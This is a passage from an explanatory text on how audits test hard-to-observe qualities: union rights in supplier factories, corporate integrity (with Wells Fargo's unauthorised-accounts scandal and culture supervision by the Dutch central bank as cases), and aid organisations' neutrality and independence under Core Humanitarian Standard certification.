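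The FLA nevertheless sided with Russell. It reversed its position only after about 110 universities had cut or failed to renew their contracts with the company. Russell then reopened the factory and recognised the union. Anner thinks the FLA's funding explains cases like this, because companies supplied about two-thirds of its membership dues and could leave for a less demanding programme. His explanation fits the Russell case better than the difficulty of detection does, since the FLA already had an expert's finding.

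The case also suggests how an auditor can deal with motives that nobody admits. ILO experts hold that once workers give a reasonable indication of a violation, the employer should have to show that none occurred. The FLA had put the burden of proof on the workers. Shifting it to the employer, who holds the records, makes the employer explain them, though it doesn't reveal what managers were thinking.

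An audit's result sometimes depends more on the criterion than on the factory. In Vietnam, where the law did not allow independent unions, FLA auditors found an average of one breach per factory of their 24 benchmarks on freedom of association. Better Work, a programme run by the ILO and the World Bank, judged every factory it inspected there to be in breach of the right to form independent unions. Anner considers Better Work's assessment more accurate, and it surely was as a description of Vietnam. But when every factory fails a test because of national law, buyers cannot use it to identify which employers treat organisers worst.

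### How much depends on the auditor

Two auditors can inspect the same factory and record different numbers of violations. Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing firm between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory over time and adjusted for other differences. The firm said it chose teams mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending better auditors to worse factories.

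The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Several features of the team shifted that number:

- Teams with a member who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations, or about 0.3 per audit.
- Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member added about 0.14, so seven more courses added roughly one violation.
- More experienced teams recorded more violations, though each further year of experience added less.
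- All-female teams recorded about 0.35 more than all-male teams, and mixed teams nearly 0.5 more.

Who paid also mattered, as it did for other auditors. Factory auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid. A higher count isn't necessarily more accurate, because a nervous or pedantic auditor can record trivial faults. Still, trained auditors and auditors new to a factory seem more likely to find real problems than to invent them.

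These effects are modest, and they reflect only differences between auditors. If every team had missed the same locked exit, the study could not have detected it. Auditors recorded 2.8 fewer violations at factories' fourth audits than at their first, which might mean that the factories had improved or that they had learned what auditors look for. The researchers excluded freedom of association and several other categories because the firm applied them only to certain factories or its auditors interpreted them differently in different countries.

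### Surprise visits, complaints and binding agreements

Defenders of factory audits can fairly point to the gains in safety and working hours. Auret van Heerden, president of the Fair Labor Association (FLA), has also argued that a big brand's contract influences a supplier more than local labour law does. But the FLA itself wrote in the mid-2000s that auditing alone would not protect workers' rights over the long term.

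Short and colleagues found that unannounced audits recorded only about 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could easily be chance. In Gujarat, the unannounced rechecks of pollution readings tested the auditors' work, and the auditors had something to lose from a false report. A surprise visit to a factory doesn't change the auditor's incentives. It also can't undo the earlier dismissal of an organiser. The FLA carried out 140 unannounced inspections in one year of the period Anner studied, and its auditors still rarely found violations of union rights.

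Goldin's criticisms in Honduras imply that auditors should interview workers individually and away from the factory. The Worker Rights Consortium, which unions, campaign groups and students supported as an alternative to the FLA, goes further by starting from workers' complaints. This brings in people who know what happened, but it works best where workers already have some organised support. Of the complaints the FLA investigated, 58% came from Central America and the Caribbean and none from Vietnam.

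After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, brands and unions signed a binding agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. *Buying with a conscience* (Barrientos, 2014) reports that by July 2014 the Accord had 170 mainly European brands, which bought from 1,500 factories. Brands and governments paid for technical experts to inspect the buildings against a stricter standard. The Accord also aimed to develop union representation, so that someone could report hazards such as locked exits between inspections. Barrientos thought it too early to say whether the improvements would last.

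Ordinary audits in Bangladesh were still weak on unions a decade after Rana Plaza. In June 2023 Shahidul Islam, a union leader, was killed as he left a factory where he had been trying to settle a dispute over unpaid wages. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh Social Audits Shortchange Workers* (2023) reports that most audit reports barely addressed freedom of association. It also reports that some reused stock wording from other factories' reports, which is not evidence that the auditor tested conditions at the factory being audited.

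Involving the ILO may not solve the problem either. Its programme in Cambodia, a branch of Better Work, assesses 703 garment factories with about 651,000 workers. *Barriers to Representation* (2024), by the Cambodian labour-rights group CENTRAL, examines whether the programme properly detects and reports the obstacles employers create for unions. Better Work could fail every factory in Vietnam on the basis of the law alone, but in Cambodia its inspectors also have to find out what each employer does to workers who try to organise.

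## Audits of company culture and stated values

Most large companies publish a statement of their values. Since the 1990s, courts and regulators have given boards reasons to have somebody check whether the company lives by it. *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019) traces the change to the Caremark decision of 1996, in which a Delaware court raised the prospect that directors could be personally liable for failing to set up a system of legal compliance. American authorities also began to go easier on companies whose culture seemed to include robust compliance systems, a judgement they made after something had gone wrong. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, bank regulators started trying to shape cultures in advance.

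Accountants care about integrity because dishonest managers can get around most other controls. They commonly use a criterion from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a group of American accounting and finance associations. Its framework covers internal control, meaning the procedures that keep a company's accounts reliable and its staff within the rules. The first principle is that the organisation "demonstrates a commitment to integrity and ethical values". Commitment is an inner state, but auditors can look for evidence that a company demonstrates it. COSO asks whether directors and managers show through their directives and behaviour that integrity matters, and whether staff and contractors understand the company's standards of conduct.

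### Testing for integrity

An auditor who applies this principle will usually collect several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the auditor can check | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Who approved it and whom it covers | Structural fact |
| Pay and bonus plans | What earns a bonus or promotion | Structural fact |
| Training records | Who completed the course, and when | Conduct, but only attendance |
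| Disciplinary cases | Who did what, and whether senior people got the same penalties | Conduct |
| Hotline data | What staff reported and what happened next | Reported conduct, mixed with perception |
| Interviews and surveys | What staff believe about their managers | Perception |

Hotline data are hard to interpret because few people call a hotline they don't trust. Ten calls a year could mean that a company has little misconduct or that its staff are afraid to call.

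*Leeds Building Society*, a case study from Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes how the mortgage lender's internal auditors examined its culture. They tested "enablers", such as policies, and "drivers", such as recruitment and pay, mostly by standard audit methods. They assessed "belief" through structured interviews and focus groups with a representative sample of staff.

In one of COSO's worked examples, a company has major deficiencies under the first principle because it has no formal ethics training, no process for evaluating individuals against its ethics policy and only ad hoc ways of handling breaches. All three are missing procedures, which reviewers look for in a mechanism review.

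### Wells Fargo's false accounts

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had a Vision & Values statement, ethics training, an ethics hotline and a team that investigated misconduct. Its retail arm, the Community Bank, set sales targets for every branch. To meet them, thousands of employees opened accounts without customers' consent, moved customers' money or falsified their details. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main federal supervisor, says in its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) that they opened millions of unauthorised accounts.

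Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with an outside law firm, describes the pressure on staff to sell. Staff called the targets "50/50 plans" because managers expected only half the regions to meet them. Bonuses and promotions depended on the results, which the bank updated daily. Every January a sales campraign raised the daily targets. Regional leaders complained about the campaign, but one witness recalled that Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, was "scared to death" that ending it would hurt sales for the whole year.

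The bank tracked a partial sign of this, the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. That share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016 as the bank gave the problem more attention. An empty account isn't necessarily a false one, since customers change their minds, but a fall of that size was a good reason to phone some customers and ask whether they had agreed to the accounts.

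Internal auditors examined the Community Bank repeatedly without doing this. In 2012 they reviewed its bonus plans and concluded that measures of service and quality adequately balanced the sales targets. They relied mainly on the plan documents and did not ask bankers how the plans affected them. That July, the head of corporate security emailed senior auditors about "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters", but they did not follow up. In December 2013 they rated the team that investigated improper sales "Effective" because the team found violations and the bank dismissed the people responsible.

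That rating may have been fair as a review of the mechanism. But a steady stream of dismissals is evidence both that detection works and that the misconduct is common, and the auditors drew only the first conclusion.

From 2013 they also rated the Community Bank's culture, which witnesses called a "squishy" concept that was hard to test with the tools they had. The ratings look odd beside the number of employees who were leaving:

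| Year | Auditors' rating of culture | Dismissals and resignations over sales violations |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Strong | 1,229 |
| 2014 | Strong | 1,327 |
| 2015 | Satisfactory | 960 |

The auditors based the "Strong" ratings on factors such as the standing of risk managers, the controls in place and what they saw at committee meetings. They could learn little from this about how staff behaved day to day in a branch that was behind on its targets.

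### What the board learned, and when

Papers for the board's audit committee had mentioned sales violations since at least 2002, but grouped them with matters such as embezzlement and expense fraud. Managers first listed sales violations for directors as a major risk in February 2014, two months after the *Los Angeles Times* exposed abuses in Los Angeles. A year later managers lowered the risk from high to medium, and the auditors said they had examined sales practices in 2014 and had no issues to report. According to the OCC, the 2014 audits that the chief auditor cited covered telephone and online sales, not the branches.

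In May 2015 the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, and the board's risk committee asked how many people the bank had dismissed. A draft answer put the number at about 1% of retail bank staff. Managers and lawyers deleted that figure during a phone call, and none of the participants who gave interviews could remember why. The committee heard only that one investigation had led to 230 dismissals. The audit committee received accurate figures for 2014 and 2015 in May 2016. In September 2016, directors learned from a settlement with regulators that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people since 2011.

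Customer and employee surveys had made things worse at Wells Fargo. The bank's directors found that good results had reassured the chief executive, John Stumpf. Yet managers attributed 70% of 230 dismissals to employees changing customers' telephone numbers, mainly to prevent the bank's quality-control callers from reaching them.

### Who should have caught it

In January 2025 the OCC decided that the former chief auditor, David Julian, and the audit director for the Community Bank, Paul McLinko, had acted recklessly. It found that both knew of the problem by 2013, and that no audit from 2014 to 2016 tested how branches opened accounts. One audit would have tested this, but the auditors removed sales practices from its scope in October 2015. Julian told the board's audit committee in November 2015 and February 2016 that this audit would focus on account opening and sales practices. He testified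 that he did not learn of the change until March 2016.

The decision also sets out what the OCC now expects of a bank's internal auditors. Their plan must cover the bank's highest risks. Monitoring risk reports does not replace testing the controls, even while managers are still changing those controls. Julian and McLinko argued that they should be held only to the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. The OCC treated those standards as a baseline and held bank auditors to its own, more specific ones.

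The OCC imposed penalties of $7 million on Julian and $1.5 million on McLinko. Both appealed, and in April the OCC (2025) settled for $100,000 and $50,000. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian accused the agency of targeting him to hide its own poor supervision. He cited a May 2015 email in which an OCC examiner wrote that management was the issue, and that by focusing on audit the agency was trying to pin the tail on "the wrong donkey". The OCC had admitted in 2017 that it acted too slowly.

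The examiner was surely right that auditors did not set the sales targets, but that doesn't excuse the gap in testing. Julian acknowledged the gap in an email when the scandal broke, writing that he would like to say his department had tested for such activity in the Community Bank, but "I don't think we did". How much of the blame was his is still open after the settlements, since no federal court ruled on it.

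In 2018 another regulator, the Federal Reserve, capped Wells Fargo's growth and required the bank to show that its governance and risk management had become effective, which outsiders could check. It lifted the cap in 2025 and ended the action in March 2026 after two third-party reviews of the improvements (Federal Reserve Board, 2026). The bank had to prove that a programme worked, which is much easier than proving that its managers had come to believe in Vision & Values.

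### Advertised values, perceived integrity and a coin toss

Wells Fargo is a single company that people study because it failed. In *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) looked for a general relationship between stated values and performance. They read the websites of the large American companies in the S&P 500 and found that about 85% had a section on corporate culture. Integrity was among the most commonly advertised values, but they detected no relationship between advertising a value and performance.

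The three economists then used surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. Employees rated whether management's actions matched its words and whether managers were honest and ethical. Companies that scored higher on these questions tended to be more productive and more profitable. This suggests that employees know something about a company that outsiders can't learn from its website. However, employees may also think better of their managers when business is going well, and companies that volunteer for a ranking of good workplaces are not typical.

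Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal tried to measure dishonest conduct directly in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014). They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and asked each to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results online. Participants knew beforehand which side would win each toss. Each win was worth $20, but they received the money only if their total at least matched that of a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial. Nobody could catch an individual lying, but honest reports from a large group should average close to 50% wins.

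Before the tosses, about half the employees answered questions about their jobs at the bank, and the rest answered questions about everyday life. The group asked about everyday life reported 51.6% wins, which is consistent with honesty. The group reminded of their profession reported 58.2%. If half of that group's tosses really lost, they misreported about 16% of the losing ones. The same kind of reminder did not make students or employees in other industries more dishonest, so the researchers blamed the business culture of banking.

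Cohn and his colleagues drew a large conclusion from one bank. In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with several hundred bank employees in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific. Reminding them of their profession did not significantly increase dishonesty. Cohn and his colleagues replied that banks with an honest culture may be more willing to let researchers in, which could hide the effect. If so, voluntary culture audits have the same selection problem. The two sets of results are also compatible if banks differ, in which case an auditor can learn little about a particular bank from a finding about bankers in general.

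### The Dutch central bank in the boardroom

A supervisor with legal powers can examine a company's culture whether or not the company volunteers. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, began supervising behaviour and culture in 2011, after financial ratios had given too little warning of a series of incidents at banks. Its team, which includes psychologists, reads documents, interviews and surveys staff, and sits in on board meetings.

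DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) uses an iceberg to explain the method. The part above the water is visible behaviour, which includes how people make decisions, lead and communicate. Group dynamics, such as rivalries on the board, lie below the surface, and "mindset", the beliefs and values that guide what people do, lies deeper still. Examiners observe behaviour and infer the lower layers from it and from what people tell them. They study groups and do not grade individuals.

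DNB reviewed its examinations of 19 banks since 2015, nine of them foreign. Employees saw their senior managers as role models at about half the banks and saw little to imitate at the other half. Roughly half the banks had an optimistic view of their own risk culture, and DNB found even less critical discussion at those banks than at others with the same habits, which is reason to doubt self-assessments. DNB mostly chose banks it was already worried about, so these figures may overstate the problems in the industry as a whole.

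The individual cases are more informative than the proportions. One bank had put risk management high on its agenda, but its top managers gave attention only to commercial successes and took no notice when staff turned away business that was too risky. Employees concluded that sales mattered more. An examiner could establish most of this from records of whom managers had praised and for what, without asking anyone about values.

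Directors may behave better when a supervisor is in the room. They can keep their tempers for one meeting, but it is harder to hide that the head of risk speaks last and for only two minutes. It is less clear whether the supervision improves banks. DNB reports better decision-making than in 2010–2015, but it is judging its own programme and has no comparison group of banks outside it. Conley and colleagues interviewed supervisors, bankers and lawyers and found a generally positive reception, but called the tangible effect "unproven". They also doubted that the approach would transfer to larger banking systems, since its reception may depend on Dutch business culture.

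DNB's own officials are fairly modest about their method. Wijnand Nuijts, who led the team, told FINSIA, an Australian professional body for finance, that it was no panacea. Steven Maijoor, DNB's chair of supervision, says in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* that he is careful not to focus too much on culture because "ultimately, this is about behaviors".

### Scores and decisions

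Critics object that a culture audit turns a judgement that needs explaining into a score that doesn't. Wells Fargo's ratings support this objection, because a director who read "Strong" could not tell that the auditors had reached that rating largely by looking at controls and attending meetings. In April 2015, Tolstedt gave the risk committee another score, telling it that 93% of branches had achieved "Acceptable" on a report card for sales quality. Such report cards are part of what Michael Power meant by organisations being "made auditable".

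Defenders of culture audits can drop the score and still examine what people decided when following a stated value would have cost money, as with the refused gift at Millbrook Pantry. An auditor at Wells Fargo could have listed what happened each time regional leaders challenged the targets or an investigation implicated a high seller. Every item on such a list has a date, a decision-maker and usually some paperwork. Any single decision may have an innocent explanation. For example, the risk officer who most likely got the 1% figure removed argued that it was unreliable. A long run of decisions that all favour sales is harder to explain in that way.

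The auditor has to choose the decisions fairly. Anyone who already knows a company failed can find a dozen damning emails, and could probably find some at an honest company too. It would be better to choose the sample beforehand, such as every sales complaint against a top-ranked branch in a given year, and count how often the company put its stated values first.

Even then, the motive may stay uncertain. The independent directors' lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, but Tolstedt declined to be interviewed. The directors concluded that she and her risk officer had kept dismissal figures from the board, but thought the two had "likely" done so to deal with the problem on their own terms, not to encourage misconduct.

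## Aid organisations: checking neutrality and independence, and certifying against a standard

Most aid organisations say that four principles guide their work. Humanity means helping people who suffer in wars and disasters, and impartiality means putting those in greatest need first. Neutrality means not taking sides in hostilities or engaging in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. Independence means being free of anyone else's political, economic, military or other aims in the places where the organisation works.

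In his 1979 commentary on the principles of the Red Cross, Jean Pictet called humanity and impartiality substantive principles, and neutrality and independence derived ones. He meant that aid workers put humanity and impartiality into practice by being neutral and independent. But neutrality does little good unless people believe in it. An ambulance can reach the wounded on both sides of a front line only if both armies let it through, and they are more likely to do so if they believe the crew isn't helping the enemy. The Red Cross definition of neutrality opens with its purpose, "In order to enjoy the confidence of all".

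Some aid organisations are uneasy about neutrality. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) focus narrowly on humanitarian work, while Oxfam, CARE and Save the Children also work on poverty and social justice, which can draw them into politics. Pictet thought that nobody could be "the champion of justice and of charity" at the same time, but many of the broader organisations see justice and charity as part of one effort to build a better world.

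Organisations that profess the principles have mostly asked governments and armies to respect them. Schenkenberg van Mierop (2016), in *Coming clean on neutrality and independence*, argues that these organisations should also have to show how they apply the principles themselves. An organisation should be able to reasonably explain its decisions and how it took the principles into account, and an assessor can then verify how it decided. Schenkenberg van Mierop ran HERE-Geneva, a humanitarian think tank, and was helping to create the Humanitarian Quality Assurance Initiative (HQAI), which now audits aid organisations, so he had some stake in the idea that such things can be checked. But governments also need a way to check them, because Red Cross guidelines recommend that a country hit by disaster admit organisations that can demonstrate how they apply the principles.

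### Checking neutrality

Schenkenberg van Mierop would begin by asking whether an organisation's work, especially its public advocacy, involves it in political controversy. An assessor can collect all its public statements from a given period and compare them with the usual guidance for practitioners, under which advocacy is compatible with neutrality if it rests on facts and first-hand witnessing and addresses the relevant parties even-handedly. The assessor can check the facts, but even-handedness is harder to judge, because an organisation that criticises each side as often as the other may be unfair to the side that commits fewer abuses.

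The ICRC avoids this problem by reporting publicly on what its staff see without attributing violations to a particular side, as it did during the fighting in Gaza in 2014 and Yemen in 2015. These messages often call for respect for the laws of war. Other organisations argue that they stay neutral as long as they side with the victims. Schenkenberg van Mierop doubts this, because victims may have political aims, and helping to further those aims can look like joining the dispute.

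An organisation can also lose access to an area because of a statement that follows the guidance. Suppose it calls on UN peacekeepers to strengthen their presence where their mandate already obliges them to protect civilians. The call only restates an existing duty, but rebels who threaten those civilians may take it as a call for troops against them. If the rebels capture the area, they may block the organisation from working there. An assessor who reads only the statement can't tell how the rebels will interpret it.

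For that reason he also asks whether the organisation has assessed how all relevant parties see it, including governments, fighters and the people it helps. An assessor can verify these efforts from records of meetings and surveys. They need not be expensive, and he suggests that drinking tea under a tree with community leaders may be enough.

The assessor should also look at what an organisation gave up to seem neutral. At an ICRC event in 2015, a former MSF representative gave an example from Myanmar. MSF felt that the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, had considerably greater needs than their Buddhist neighbours, but it set up a clinic in a Buddhist community so that people would not see it as siding with the Rohingya. To appear neutral, MSF compromised somewhat on impartiality, which is one of the ends that neutrality is supposed to serve.

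The decision could still make sense on Pictet's terms if it protected MSF's access to the Rohingya. Suppose, with invented figures, that an organisation could treat 10,000 Rohingya patients next year but faces a 40% chance of expulsion before it treats any, so it can expect to treat 6,000. If a clinic for the majority takes up a fifth of its capacity, it can treat at most 8,000 Rohingya, and they benefit only if the clinic cuts the chance of expulsion below 25%. An assessor can ask whether anyone made a comparison like this, and what they knew about how the majority would react. Without such evidence, the organisation's claim that it had to appear neutral could be an excuse for working where it was easier.

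Schenkenberg van Mierop gives a similar example from Yemen. When Action contre la Faim, an aid organisation based in Paris, opened a new mission there, it chose to work in government-controlled areas rather than insecure areas held by the armed opposition. Security may well justify that choice, but an opposition commander could reasonably see it as favouring the government.

### Whose perception counts

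In a 1998 conference report on aid and neutrality, Nicholas Morris wrote that a combatant's perception of an aid operation had become "the practical measure of its neutrality". This perception matters because fighters decide whether a convoy gets through and whether its drivers survive. After an ICRC delegate was killed in Afghanistan in 2003, the organisation had to ask whether people there could still see it as neutral.

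Campaigners for accountability in aid have concentrated instead on its recipients. Schenkenberg van Mierop worries that this focus has reduced dialogue with authorities and opposition groups. Focusing on recipients also leaves open which community members to ask. People an organisation has not yet reached may see it differently from those it has helped, and community leaders may not represent their communities' interests.

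He recommends MSF's study of itself, *In the Eyes of Others* (2012), edited by Caroline Abu Sa'Da. The researchers asked patients, health authorities, MSF's own staff and other institutions how they understood MSF's neutrality, impartiality and independence. The study suggested that MSF needed relations with political actors and more precise communication. Abu Sa'Da found that most of the general public did not know where MSF's money came from, although MSF treats its financial independence as part of its identity. An auditor could confirm from the accounts that MSF takes little government money, but the accounts would not show whether local people consider it independent.

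Ashley Jackson's *Negotiating Perceptions* (2014) examines how the Taliban and the Somali group Al-Shabaab saw aid agencies. Schenkenberg van Mierop cites her research to illustrate that acceptance also depends on what an organisation does, how it works and how good the results are. Acceptance is therefore a poor proxy for neutrality. A commander might tolerate a partisan organisation because it runs the only good hospital in the district, and expel a neutral one because its clinic is useless to him.

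People can also be wrong about an organisation. In 2006, during the uproar over the Danish cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad, Chechnya expelled the Danish Refugee Council, which had nothing to do with the cartoons. The expulsion showed that the authorities no longer accepted the organisation, but it wasn't evidence that the organisation had behaved badly.

Different groups will often disagree. In the ICRC's daily experience, each side in a conflict accuses it of siding with the other. Complaints from both sides don't prove neutrality, because both would also complain about an organisation that favoured each of them in turn or served everybody badly. Averaging the answers can hide a split between groups, as in the Millbrook survey. An assessor should report each group's view separately and check specific complaints against other evidence, such as how much aid went to each side of the front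 line.

### Checking independence

An assessor can check whether governments control an organisation by looking at who sits on its board, who appoints its head and who gives it instructions. For some organisations, the answer is already clear. UN agencies take instructions from member states. National Red Cross and Red Crescent societies act as auxiliaries to their governments, and some have government officials or their relatives on their boards. During the wars in the Balkans, some local Red Cross officials were relatives of the leaders of Serbia and of the Bosnian Serb republic.

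Schenkenberg van Mierop would examine such organisations' "firewalls" rather than fail them automatically. Firewalls are safeguards meant to keep political interference out of decisions about aid. An assessor could read the rules and then look for occasions when they were tested, such as a minister asking for aid to go to a loyal district. If nobody ever made such a request, the firewall may be sound but remains untested.

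Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have fewer formal ties to governments, but can still have trouble keeping their distance. In 2001 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, called them "such an important part of our combat team". In 2013 the International Rescue Committee appointed former British foreign secretary David Miliband as its president. Neither fact shows that a government influenced where anyone sent aid. Some NGOs have given better evidence of independence by refusing money from their home governments because those governments were fighting in the war concerned. An organisation that cared little about independence would be less likely to give up that income.

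Financial independence matters because an organisation that has to raise money before each operation can't freely decide where to respond. Donors often earmark their grants for a specific crisis or activity. An assessor can compare project proposals with the donor's stated priorities and with the organisation's own assessment of needs. The assessor can also read the contracts, because some donors want their names or logos on vehicles, and organisations differ in how hard they resist.

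Schenkenberg van Mierop's most concrete proposal is a minimum share of income that an organisation must be free to spend as it chooses. He left the percentage for a forum of aid agencies to set, perhaps with different levels for different types of organisation. He wanted the forum to bear in mind that private money made up an estimated 30% or so of humanitarian funding in 2011.

However, the share of an organisation's income that comes from private donors can differ from the share it can spend freely. An organisation with an income of $100 million might receive $60 million from governments for named crises and another $25 million from them to spend as it likes. Private donors give the other $15 million, of which $5 million is for a particular appeal. The organisation can then spend 35% of its income freely, although only 15% is private.

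An accountant could verify that figure more easily than almost anything else in the framework, but it would still be only a proxy for independence. If the whole $25 million comes from one government, the organisation may anticipate that government's wishes, even unconsciously. Schenkenberg van Mierop therefore also wants assessors to look at how many donors an organisation has. In 2015 one government pledged the full amount of a UN appeal for Yemen while it was fighting there. A fixed minimum would also tempt organisations to relabel loosely earmarked grants as unearmarked. Financial independence has drawbacks too. MSF refuses government funds for its work in armed conflicts, and some of its representatives admit off the record that taking so little government money has shrunk its network of contacts.

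Operational independence means having the vehicles, staff and expertise to work without relying on people with other aims. An organisation that moves its goods in army trucks may seem to be part of the army's operation. International guidelines allow military help only as a last resort, so an assessor can ask whether the organisation first tried to build its own capacity or find civilian transport. The check is harder in places such as Somalia and Syria, where foreign organisations often work through local groups. There, the assessor has to examine the relationship between the foreign organisation and the local group, and whether anyone else interfered with deliveries.

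### Efforts, decisions and reasons

Schenkenberg van Mierop's framework distinguishes what an organisation does, which an assessor can verify, from how others see it, which an assessor has to gauge. Actions can be verified if they leave a trace, such as a refused grant, a meeting with a rebel commander or a survey that ranked one district as needier than another, but the reasons behind a decision are harder to verify. Minutes can show that managers discussed impartiality before they opened a clinic, but they may already have decided to open it because a donor wanted it. Managers can also write minutes with an assessor in mind.

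A "reasonable explanation" is also a weak test, because a capable manager can find one for almost any single decision. An assessor would learn more from a long run of cases, as with the sales decisions at Wells Fargo. She could take every programme that an organisation started over five years, pick out those in which its own ranking of needs conflicted with a donor's preference, and count how often it followed the donor. If it did so in 19 of 20 cases, it would not look independent, even with a reasonable explanation for each decision. An evaluation team could do this count, and the UN Evaluation Group issued guidance on evaluating the humanitarian principles in 2024.

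An assessor can survey perceptions, but a good survey is hard to carry out in a war. Fighters rarely fill in questionnaires, and frightened civilians may give whichever answer seems safest.

### How certification works

An aid organisation can have outsiders audit it against the Core Humanitarian Standard (CHS), which sets out nine commitments to people affected by crises, including timely support, safe ways to complain and responsible use of money. The first edition appeared in 2014. The second, published in 2024, has 50 requirements under the nine commitments. An organisation may declare for itself that it is working towards applying the standard, but it needs a recognised, objective verification before it can claim to comply.

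The CHS Alliance, a membership body for aid organisations, owns the verification scheme. Its *Verification scheme Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) describes three options: self-assessment, independent verification and certification. All use the same indicators but differ in rigour. Certification begins with an initial audit, followed by maintenance audits in each of the next two years (CHS Alliance, 2020). The certifier must be independent and accredited, meaning that another body has checked its competence. RI&CA, which inspected the Karachi factory before the fire, lacked accreditation under the standard it was using. Accreditation gives some assurance that a certifier follows proper procedures, but it can't make up for gaps in the criteria.

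HQAI carries out these audits and has used the 2024 edition since April 2025, according to CHS Alliance. For each requirement, auditors work through a list of "measurable components" in CHS Alliance's *Core Humanitarian Standard on Quality and Accountability Verification Framework* (2024). Requirement 2.2, for example, is that organisations use fair, impartial and transparent criteria to decide which programmes to run and whom to help. It has one component for programmes and another for the people they help. For each component, the auditor asks whether people in the community confirm that it is met and whether the organisation has effective methods for achieving it.

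CHS Alliance's *Core Humanitarian Standard on Quality and Accountability Verification Guide* (2025) advises auditors to answer such questions by triangulating, which means comparing evidence from different methods and places rather than relying on a single interview or site. For requirement 2.2, they might read the selection criteria, see whether the criteria are on a village noticeboard, interview staff, look for complaints and talk to residents. They also have to establish that the organisation's methods exist, that staff use them and that the methods consistently produce the intended result. In principle, this goes further than a mechanism review because it includes the result.

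Auditors need not survey a statistically representative sample, which might take too much time and money. They look for a general trend across different groups and weigh the significance of any outliers, so not everyone has to agree. This can go wrong where impartiality matters most. Suppose 54 of 60 residents say that the organisation chose recipients fairly, and the six who disagree all belong to one minority. The trend is favourable, but an organisation that discriminated against that minority would produce the same answers. The guide does tell auditors to include different groups when they sample, and a careful auditor would investigate why the six disagreed, but a hurried one could record only that 90% agreed.

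The auditors then score each requirement from 0 to 4:

| Score | Meaning | Result in a certification audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not met, and serious enough to compromise the whole commitment | Major non-conformity |
| 1 | Not met | Minor non-conformity |
| 2 | Met, but with a weakness that could cause problems later | Conformity with an observation |
| 3 | Met consistently throughout the organisation | Conformity |
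| 4 | Met in an exemplary way | Exemplary conformity |

The guide's example of a score of 2 is a team that has agreed to work in a certain way and does so consistently, but hasn't updated its procedures or training. The worry is that the practice will disappear when the team's members leave. This is sensible, but it also means an organisation can raise its score by writing things down. Ten of the 50 requirements go further by calling for a "coherent organisational approach". To assess this, auditors look at how the organisation checks its own work, much as Michael Power described.

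The score for a commitment is the average of its requirements' scores, or 0 if any requirement scores 0. Under what appears to be an earlier version of the grid, from CHS Alliance, a 0 also prevented certification. A 1 lowers the commitment's score much less. If an organisation scores 3 on five of the six requirements in commitment 9 and 1 on the other, its average is about 2.7, which looks like a pass even though it has failed a requirement. Anyone relying on an audit therefore needs to see each requirement's score.

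Cost affects who gets certified. CHS Alliance (2019) reported that people saw certification as too expensive and often out of reach for smaller organisations. Members had paid for verification themselves, and only seven organisations had used an HQAI fund that subsidises it. A small local charity without a certificate may therefore be as good as a large international one with one. The same report found a consensus that verification improves the quality of members' services, but this is a shared belief rather than a measured improvement.

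### Neutrality and independence in the standard

Schenkenberg van Mierop recounts a heated debate about neutrality among the drafters of the first edition of the CHS in 2014. Some thought the principle essential for keeping humanitarian work separate from other activities, while others wanted to leave it out because parts of their own work did not fit it. They compromised by including neutrality with a footnote explaining that some organisations do not think it rules out advocacy on accountability and justice. The text also required that accepting resources should not compromise an organisation's independence. Schenkenberg van Mierop feared that this would remain "a hollow statement" without a benchmark such as his minimum share of free funds.

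The second edition is weaker on both principles. Its introduction describes the Core Humanitarian Standard as founded on humanity, impartiality, independence and neutrality. Impartiality then reappears in requirement 2.2, but none of the 50 requirements names neutrality or independence. Nor does any measurable component in the CHS Alliance framework, so auditors have nothing to score under either name. Several requirements come close:

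| Requirement | What auditors test | What no component tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Communications | Whether messages about communities, including advocacy, are accurate, respectful and ethical, with people's consent | Whether the advocacy takes sides |
| 2.2 Selection criteria | Whether the organisation chooses programmes and recipients by fair, impartial and transparent criteria | Whether warring parties see the aid as neutral |
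| 6.1 Coordination | Whether the work complements that of local groups and others | Whether the organisation keeps its distance from authorities who are fighting |
| 8.4 Code of conduct | Whether staff follow a code that bans at least exploitation, abuse, harassment, discrimination and misuse of resources | Whether staff publicly support a party to the conflict |
| 9.3 Funding | Whether raising and allocating money compromises the organisation's "commitments and values" | Whether donors influence decisions, or how much money is free of conditions |
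| 9.5 Risks | Whether the organisation manages risks such as fraud, corruption and conflicts of interest | Whether it resists political pressure |

Requirement 9.3 is similar to the 2014 clause on independence, but it replaces "independence" with "commitments and values". An organisation that lists independence among its values should still have to protect it, but one that has never promised independence can take money from a government fighting in the conflict, on that government's terms, without breaking any commitment of its own. It might still breach the rest of 9.3, which requires fundraising to be ethical, but the auditor would have to decide what counts as ethical.

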